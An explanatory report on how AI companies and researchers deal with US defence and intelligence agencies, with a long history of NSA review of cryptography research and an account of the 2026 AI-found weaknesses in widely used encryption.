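# How AI Companies and Researchers Deal with Defence and Intelligence Agencies

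## What do AI companies and intelligence agencies want from each other?

AI companies and researchers deal regularly with armed forces and intelligence agencies. The companies sell them software, and some give the government unreleased models to test. Researchers publish papers that intelligence analysts read, and some advise officials or go to work for them. Much of this happens in public, but the rest is secret because the law requires the government side to keep it so.

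The national-security community consists of a state's defence ministry, armed forces, intelligence agencies and related offices, plus the contractors and advisers who serve them. The intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse secret and open information for a government, make up the intelligence community. Most of the public evidence about how these communities deal with AI developers is American.

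### The American agencies

*Members of the IC*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists 18 members of the US intelligence community. Nine belong to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which is independent of any department, supplies intelligence to senior policymakers, and its director manages the country's human sources. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects American information systems. An AI model that finds flaws in software is useful for both jobs.

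The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community, oversees its budget and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence (ODNI, *What We Do*). In July 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff cut hours before a vote on his successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer 2026) reported that by late October Clayton was undoing the work of his last two predecessors.

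Clayton, who oversees the budget of agencies that use AI companies' models, now also helps police those companies. On October 4 President Trump put him in charge of a new federal task force on AI, whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and whose remit includes outreach to AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Two weeks later, Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reported that the task force was focusing on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

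Two smaller offices handle much of the everyday contact. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the military's adoption of AI. It reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved it under the department's research and engineering chief (CDAO, 2025). Some analysts feared that the move would reduce the office's influence, but Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office work faster. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services and was previously chief data officer for the Pentagon's intelligence and security chief, according to CDAO's *Leadership*.

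The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. The government has made it industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is not a military or intelligence body, but experts from other agencies can take part in its testing, and some of that testing can happen in classified settings. A company that deals with CAISI may therefore also be dealing with the national-security community.

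### Secrets and who may see them

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The Obama White House's Executive Order 13526 sets three levels according to the harm that officials would expect from disclosure: "exceptionally grave damage" to national security for Top Secret, "serious damage" for Secret, and damage for Confidential.

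A security clearance is a formal decision that someone is eligible to see classified material up to a given level. Officials, soldiers and employees of contractors can hold one. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), from a job site for cleared workers, cites an ODNI figure of about 3.7 million holders at the end of fiscal 2023. It puts the usual wait at 90 to 120 days for Secret and 180 to 365 days for Top Secret, which is slow for an industry that replaces its best models several times a year.

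A person eligible to see classified information must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information, according to the IT Law Wiki's summary of the order. Whoever holds the information must check that the recipient meets these conditions before sharing it. At an AI company, a handful of cleared engineers may therefore know what an agency does with the product but be forbidden to tell the colleagues who built it.

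Language models fit badly with this system. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the software firm Unstructured, explains that an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If an agency trained one assistant on all its files, that analyst could ask it for the sources' real names. The common remedy, called retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the secrets out of the model. Software searches only the documents the analyst may see and passes the relevant ones to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Many such systems then erase the exchange when the session ends. Several small firms make a living by building these systems for the government.

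### Why AI differs from aircraft and nuclear weapons

Technologists have long worked with the military. Defence money built much of Silicon Valley. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made silicon chips under defence contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. In earlier cases, the state either led the work itself or was the most important customer. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet came out of Pentagon research. By contrast, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, notes that the private sector has dominated AI since the rise of deep learning and owns almost 94% of the computing power in the United States, which has about three quarters of the world's total.

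Private ownership cannot be the whole difference, because private firms make combat aircraft too. The other part is bargaining power. The Pentagon is the only buyer of things like missiles and aircraft carriers, and it grew used to setting the terms. Lauren Dailey, a former procurement specialist at the Pentagon's technology-buying unit in Silicon Valley, said in a 2021 podcast quoted by the Bulletin that the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Spending figures support her claim. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion in 2025. The Bulletin found that nine notable AI firms together had a little over $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

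An agency that wants the best model must persuade a company that can do without its business, and must ask that company what its next model will be able to do. The Pentagon would like to depend less on others. Stanley described plans for national computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, where the department could train very large models on classified data. Meanwhile, it is renting computing capacity from industry.

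### What the agencies seek

Defence and intelligence agencies want, first of all, the models themselves. On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks, and within hours it added an eighth, Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the other seven as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. The approval covers networks that carry secret data and some that are more highly classified. AI was already widely used on ordinary networks. Stanley said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform for commercial models, had 1.2 million users. The Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, had more than 50,000. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike more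 than 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran, though he was asking Congress for money at the time.

Expertise is harder to buy because so much of it is concentrated in a few companies. One way to get it is to borrow people, as the Army has done by swearing in four technology executives, including Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, to serve in its innovation corps.

Agencies also want early warning of new capabilities. Egan and her co-authors argue that officials need it because defences take time to build and a government that waits for full proof may act too late. CAISI's agreements serve this purpose. Developers often give its testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* traces the practice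 to agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated.

The government also wants some influence over dangerous results, but its position here is weaker because it relies largely on the companies' consent. This is true even under Executive Order 14409, which has the NSA set a classified threshold for models with strong cyber capabilities. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from openness, and they want officials to prepare a mandatory scheme in case it does.

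The sharpest conflict so far has been over how the government may use the models. Anthropic asked for assurances that its Claude models would not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by barring federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company, and Anthropic sued. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that the dispute also kept the company out of the May agreements. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, concluded that relying on any one partner is irresponsible. Breaking Defense reported that, despite the ban, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities that was not yet public. If so, the government wanted the model enough to make an exception to its own ban.

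### What companies and researchers seek

Revenue is the obvious motive, but its importance varies widely by firm. For Google or Microsoft, Pentagon work is a small part of the business. Ask Sage, which sells a secure interface to commercial models, did about 65% of its business with the Defense Department, and the analytics company BigBear.ai paid $250 million for it, according to German. The military can also offer things companies cannot buy elsewhere. Stanley listed large amounts of operational data and the chance to test systems in live environments.

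AI companies need more protection from spies as their models become more valuable. Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee placed a recording device in an executive conference room, a case that Jay Clayton has linked to competition in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). A company can secure its own offices, but it has no sources inside foreign intelligence services, so it depends on the government to learn who is being sent to spy on it and how. It also depends on the government for information about hackers and about the weapons-related uses that its safety team ought to test for.

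Companies also want to influence policy, though they advertise this motive least. The Bulletin found that the nine firms it studied had raised their spending on defence-specific lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024 the firms and their employees also gave about 60% more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Traditional arms makers still spend far more. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the Pentagon's AI programmes, says that leading AI companies have portrayed heavy regulation as a danger to national security.

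The people inside a company don't all want the same thing either. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, the forerunner of today's targeting system, and Google let the contract lapse. During the Anthropic dispute, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but both companies signed agreements that spring.

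Independent researchers have less to sell than AI companies do. They want officials to listen to them, and they need funding. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* is a fair example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025 with money from the charity Founders Pledge, and its recommendations are addressed to Congress and the White House. One of its three authors, Spencer Michaels, is an independent researcher and a former intern at the think tank. Jobs also draw researchers and agencies together, and people move in both directions. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, now studies defence technology at another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

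### The routes between them

Information, people, money and technology pass between AI companies and intelligence agencies through regular channels. Some of these channels are more visible to outsiders than others, and some go through an intermediary.

| Route | Open or secret | Direct or through an intermediary | What goes to the agencies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published work | Open | Direct | Methods, results, signs of new capabilities | Research grants, requests to change or delay a text |
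| Think tanks | Open reports, private meetings | Intermediary | Policy proposals, technical explanation | A hearing, and a sense of what worries officials |
| Conferences | Mostly open | Both | Demonstrations, contacts | Statements of need, introductions to buyers |
| Brokers, such as the investor In-Q-Tel and the software firm Palantir | Deals often public, uses often secret | Intermediary | Products fitted to secret networks | Investment, access to customers |
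| Contracts | Existence often public, terms mostly secret | Direct, or beneath another firm's contract | Models, engineers' time | Money, operational data, requirements |
| Model testing | Agreements public, many results secret | Direct | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Findings about risks, suggested fixes |
| Briefings, the CIA's among them | Mostly secret | Direct | News of capabilities and of suspicious approaches | Warnings about spies and hackers |

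Real cases often fit more than one row. Claude was among the first language models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it got there in 2024 through a deal between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic supplied the model, and users reached it through secure software that Palantir ran on Amazon's servers.

### How outsiders learn about secret dealings

Knowledge of the secret dealings comes mainly from leaks, official statements, and court or contract records, each with its own slant. Officials announce what reflects well on them. In May, the Pentagon named the eight companies but did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, the companies would receive. Some of the firms were still settling the details. A leak may be accurate but impossible to check, as with the NSA's reported use of Mythos. Lawsuits reveal contract terms, but only when the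 parties are in dispute, so the public knows more about the limits Anthropic wanted than about those its rivals accepted.

Congress knows little more about the contracts. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator and a critic of the war in Iran, complained to the defence secretary in July that his department had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". She lacked even basic information. She requested the text of the eight agreements and asked whether the terms were the same for every company and why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

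Ordinary contract records are less useful than they once were. The Pentagon now prefers to buy software through Other Transaction agreements, which are flexible deals exempt from the standard purchasing rules. It signed about 7,400 of them in 2024, worth $18 billion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They do not appear in USAspending, the public database of federal contracts, and the yearly list sent to Congress is not public. In 2021 and 2022, the department's inspector general found that the Pentagon did not know how many such agreements it had or what they were worth.

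## How does published research reach the agencies, and when do they ask for it to be held back?

Publishing is the easiest way for a researcher to inform a government, since it requires no clearance, contract or contacts in Washington. Analysts use the term open-source intelligence for what they learn from public material such as papers, news, patents and procurement notices. They learn about methods from research papers and get test results from the reports that developers release with new models. Those results often include how much help a model offers with hacking or biological weapons. Companies also publish accounts of how people misuse their products, from which an agency can learn about its own adversaries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Within weeks a House committee had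 asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about it.

A published result can change what a government does without anyone meeting an official. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when NIST was considering HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message), as a possible standard. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that two years of expert review had missed. The finding cut the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from 2^64 operations to about 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

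Some authors write with officials in mind. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued on December 4 against slowing down research of this kind. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer with a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, published the article in Fortune rather than in a venue for cryptographers. Anthropic (2026) cited it the next day in a joint statement with OpenAI, and the White House shared that statement on X, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

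Analysts in every other country can read published papers too, so agencies sometimes ask for prepublication review, in which an author shows them a text before publication and they can request changes or a delay. The best-documented American disputes over this review concern cryptography, the mathematics of codes and ciphers. The NSA has an interest in the subject because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

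### What silence gives away

Withholding papers can tip off a rival. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak announced that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, searched the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he saw that the American physicists who had written so much about fission had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the subject had become a military secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

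Flyorov was right that fission papers were being withheld. American physicists had begun holding them back in 1940, through a voluntary committee, to keep them from Germany. He worked this out without spies, by noticing which papers were missing from the library. It is less clear how much his letter mattered, since Soviet spies in Britain had already told Moscow about the British bomb project.

A gap in the journals is strong evidence of secrecy only if it would be surprising without secrecy. Fission had been the most exciting topic in physics, so the gap was very surprising. A gap that outsiders noticed in autumn 2026 was harder to interpret. AI companies were releasing mathematical proofs in bulk, and Birch passed on the observation that OpenAI's list of 376 papers had nothing on cryptography. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, accepted this as some evidence that the labs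 were withholding results too dangerous to publish, but he also offered an innocent explanation. Proving a conjecture that experts already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks no codes, whereas attacking a cipher takes a new idea, which Cook thought demanded more creativity. This explanation was reasonable, but a week later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the suspicion that they had unpublished findings.

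### The fight over academic cryptography

Until the 1970s American cryptography was largely the NSA's domain, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The best techniques were secret, and almost only soldiers, diplomats and spies used them. Then academics, among them Martin Hellman's group at Stanford, developed public-key cryptography. In older systems the same secret key locked and unlocked a message, so the two sides had to share it beforehand. In a public-key system the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. This lets strangers communicate securely, as a shopper and an online shop do today.

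Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* why published research on cryptography alarmed the government. Foreign states might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. Published work might also help someone attack American codes. Replacing those codes would take a long time, since some of the encoding machines then in service dated from soon after the Second World War and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Wallerstein also gives the opposing argument that American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication, and that if secrecy denied them good encryption, foreign agents could do great damage by tampering with their data.

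The first open clash came in 1977. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had scheduled a symposium with several important cryptography papers, including work from Hellman's group. Joseph Meyer, a member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, wrote to warn that presenting the papers might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The law counted military cryptography as a munition, and the government held that a talk could count as an export if foreigners had access to it.

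The Stanford researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. Professors presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the work if the matter went to court, which it never did. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. That may well be true, but the people who received the letter could not have known that and had to plan as if the threat were official.

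In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, one of its professors, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a formal order not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. If he did, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order, which the National Research Council attributes to the NSA, came with no justification, end date or instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order over a cheap device for scrambling phone calls. Both cases caused an outcry in the press, and by October 1978 the government had lifted both orders.

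### The Inman letters and the research grants

Research funding gave the NSA a less public way to influence cryptography. Most academic cryptographers depended on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research. In 1975 one of them asked the foundation whether only the NSA could legally pay for cryptography research, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for this. Two years later NSA representatives visited, and a foundation official agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment, on the condition that the foundation would not accept advice to reject a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons.

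In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented RSA, the best-known public-key system. The NSA had decided that publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men seek funding from the agency instead. According to the National Research Council, the NSA offered to take over the funding of all unclassified cryptography, which would have let it check every proposal for secrets. Some people saw this as the two agencies competing for control of the field. A decision at White House level left both of them funding it.

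The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he immediately report any results that might need classification, let the foundation review them, and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the same wording. MIT already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, so the agency would have seen the work anyway, but the clause would have added a power to delay publication. MIT negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. The NSA's own programme of unclassified grants made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year.

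### Voluntary review and what came of it

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected the idea. One reason was that no member had sought a security clearance for the work, so the group could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

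The group settled on a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida was the group's only dissenter. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would prepare the way for a compulsory one.

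By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure, a sizeable share for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In 1996 Davida's compulsory scheme had still not been introduced, and the National Research Council found the existing procedure still in effect. The NSA had made only a few requests for changes, and academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

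These figures are encouraging but limited evidence, because anyone who expected trouble could just not submit, and nobody can count the projects that researchers avoided. The most important ideas, public-key cryptography and RSA, were already public before the review began. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it disliked reviewing papers that journals were already considering. Wallerstein also doubted that the model would transfer to other subjects. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, its papers rarely caused a problem, and it had an agency that understood the work.

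Decades later, Inman said that in hindsight he would have worried less about damage to the NSA's eavesdropping and taken more interest in how quickly the researchers could get encryption into use, to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Keeping Secrets*, a history of the Stanford dispute, judged that both sides' concerns had proved justified. Strong encryption spread beyond the government's control, and the private sector turned out to need it.

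### The encryption findings of 2026

In 2026, AI models found the blockbuster result the NSA had feared. The NSA had worried in 1977 that strong encryption would spread, but by 2026 it had spread, and the agency now worried that someone would break it.

Much of the internet relies on two kinds of public-key cryptography. RSA is secure as long as nobody can quickly find the factors of very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem and gives similar protection with much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so NIST has published post-quantum standards to replace them. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that gave federal agencies until 2035 to switch, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.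 That timetable makes sense if the danger comes from quantum computers that nobody has yet built, but it would be too slow if someone found a faster attack that runs on ordinary computers.

**Summer.** VandeHei reported in Axios that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than they expected on the mathematics behind encryption. By his account, they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could, given enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months. VandeHei did not name his sources and could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

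On November 30, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), which quotes the story, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have acted at the government's request, on his own judgement, or both.

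On the same day, Anthropic published separate results about lattices. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had already shown them to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The main result was a theoretical quantum attack, which Goldwasser says would take astronomical resources to use against real systems. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, had just cautioned that even a bombshell paper is a long way from a method for reading real traffic. For about two days, one could think that the rumours had been about this work and that the matter was closed.

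On December 2, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the AI developers, backed the call that day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a mathematician interviewed by Paoletto called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

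Outsiders searched the NSA's guidance for clues, much as Flyorov had searched the journals. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) the same day. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while large RSA keys might be adequate for a while. These curves include P-256, which protects a large part of the web. A quantum computer would defeat both RSA and elliptic curves, so guidance that is stricter about one of them suggests some other kind of attack. The inference is clever but not certain. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as weakened, and that the government had never approved them for its national security systems.

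Other hints conflicted with Valsorda's. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his firm had received a briefing it could not fully share and that people should assume RSA was affected too. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a tip from a source he trusted that P-256 was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in a technical sense. Experts expect the best attack on P-256 to take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster and would count as a break, but it would still be far too slow to use.

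On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said that the flaws did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Neither company would publish its methods or say exactly when it had found the flaws. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

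**December 6 to 8.** VandeHei's account appeared the next day. Reuters also reported that the labs had paused their cryptography research under pressure from the NSA, and that the agency was weighing sweeping restrictions on the field. On December 8 the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked firms to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

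The denial is compatible with the reports, because an agency could ask for a pause in one small field and still say, truthfully enough, that it was not slowing technology in general. Some such request probably took place, since two news organisations reported the pause and Chen's instruction to his staff fits with it. But both organisations may have relied on the same officials, and nobody has published the request. Its wording, its length and the companies' replies remain unknown.

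### Is there a good case for holding back?

The arguments for limiting publication of a method are much stronger than the arguments for limiting the search for one.

Companies need time to find and replace every use of the old algorithms, and Sabin notes that some equipment keeps the same protection for its entire working life. If the labs published now, anyone could use the method against whoever had not yet switched. The NSA adds that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching to new algorithms does not protect those recordings. If the weakness is serious, they are protected only because few people know how to exploit it, which is an argument for keeping the method secret well after the switch is complete.

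Goldwasser accepts most of this. She welcomes closer coordination between the labs, the agencies and academic cryptographers, and she thinks people who find a flaw in a system already in use should disclose it carefully. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that mathematics does not stay inside national borders or a handful of laboratories, so adversaries will reach the same results while the people who might have prepared for them make no progress. The article declares her commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on data while it stays encrypted. Such products mostly rely on lattices, so the company benefits if the public trusts lattice cryptography.

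The best evidence for her argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately and within months of each other. This suggests that the discovery depended more on a sufficiently capable model than on rare insight, and that any developer with a comparable model could repeat it. It doesn't show that a rival would do so soon, because both companies are at the frontier and have unreleased models. A pause therefore gains at most the time the nearest rival needs to catch up, and less if the rival learns where to look. The NSA's warning has probably helped rivals learn this, since the agency could hardly tell people to replace certain algorithms without drawing attention to them.

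Fear of theft is the best argument for pausing the research as well as the publication. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, and the NSA says that foreign spies are after their technology and staff. A secret method at a poorly guarded company may be worse than a published one, because the thief can use it while nobody else knows to defend against it. A pause would keep new methods from being developed and then stolen, but some of the work already exists, and better security would do more to protect that than a pause.

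A pause would also hold back work on checking that lattice-based standards are sound, and the whole plan for defence is to move to those standards. When Anthropic's lattice results came out, Valsorda found them mildly reassuring because the labs were evidently attacking the new standards and had managed nothing better. Chen's instruction to OpenAI's researchers, as int08h quotes it, covered lattice problems as well as factoring and discrete logarithms. If every lab followed the same rule, the world would hurry onto new algorithms without using the strongest available tools to test them. The joint statement agrees with Goldwasser on this point and says that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities so that defenders hear of weaknesses early, though the labs want to keep doing research in any case.

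Keeping the findings secret also does harm. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, thinks the lack of reliable information is pushing organisations into a rushed upgrade, like the work done before the year 2000 to fix computers' dates but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important systems down. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, could have eased the rush, but its only statement came late on December 3, named no algorithms and did not appear to address the private findings. The government could have named the affected algorithms and roughly estimated the attack's cost while keeping the method secret. Businesses would then have known what to replace first, and a foreign intelligence service would have learned little that wasn't already on Valsorda's blog.

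### Who could refuse, and who knows now

| Who | What they faced | Price of refusing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's group, 1977 | An NSA employee's warning against presenting papers | Possible prosecution under export law | They presented, and the government took no action |
| Davida, 1978 | A secrecy order on an invention | A fine and up to two years in prison | The government lifted the order after protests |
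| Adleman and Rivest, 1980 | An NSA proposal to fund them in place of the NSF | Possible loss or delay of a grant | The NSF paid both, with reporting conditions |
| Authors under voluntary review | An invitation to show manuscripts to the NSA | None | The NSA objected to two of about 46 papers |
| AI companies, 2026 | A reported request to pause research | Unknown | Some appear to have paused |
| Outside experts who know of the 2026 findings | Secrecy | Losing access to further information | Most have kept quiet |

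The academics of the 1970s were in a better position to refuse than they may have felt. Their results were their own, and they had universities with lawyers, a funder other than the NSA, and a press that took their side. Only Davida and the Seattle engineers faced legal orders, and bad publicity got those orders lifted within months.

AI companies are in an even stronger position in principle, because they are rich, the government wants their models, and no public order compels them to stop any research. But they also want things from the government, such as contracts and protection from spies, and VandeHei reports that the NSA quietly examines unreleased models and has sometimes slowed them. The companies may therefore find it hard to turn down a polite request. Their researchers have less freedom than Hellman, who could present his work over an objection. An OpenAI employee who disagrees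 with Chen needs the company's models to do the work at all.

The study group's scheme applied to manuscripts, but restraint now also extends to AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that the models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards should slow criminals and foreign services, but they may also slow an honest university cryptographer who wants to test a cipher and has no part in the discussions between the labs and the government.

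Few organisations and people have the unpublished knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have it, though each may know only its own part. The NSA and CAISI know at least what the companies told them. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Cloudflare and some academic cryptographers also know something. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers are sworn to secrecy. If they talk, they risk being shut out of the biggest event of their careers.

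Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses and kept quiet so it could use them. If so, the present rush was avoidable. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" is slight evidence against this, though an official whose agency depends on the NSA would be unlikely to say anything else. There is also slight evidence for it from the 1970s, when the NSA suggested changes to the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM had designed for government and business. Many people suspected sabotage, and cutting the key length from 128 to 56 bits did weaken the cipher. But according to the National Research Council, some of the other changes appear to have strengthened it against a form of attack that was not widely known at the time. The NSA was evidently ahead of published research, and outsiders took years to realise it.

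The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. No outside body has a say in when the labs' methods are published, either. Under the 1980s scheme, an author who disagreed with the NSA could at least appeal to a panel on which the agency's appointees were a minority.

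## What do think tanks carry between the two sides, and who pays them?

Think tanks are research organisations, mostly nonprofit, that study public policy and try to influence it. An analyst can learn what a model does from a published paper, but papers seldom include advice for officials on what to do about it. Think tanks try to supply that advice. A single think tank may take money from both an AI company and the Pentagon, employ people who have worked for either, and host meetings between the two.

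### From a grant to a government job

Usually a donor first makes a general gift or funds a particular project, and researchers then write a report with recommendations for specific offices or committees. Much of the work that follows is less visible. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a study of think-tank funding, describes scholars who advise Congress and the executive branch on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify at them and help draft legislation.

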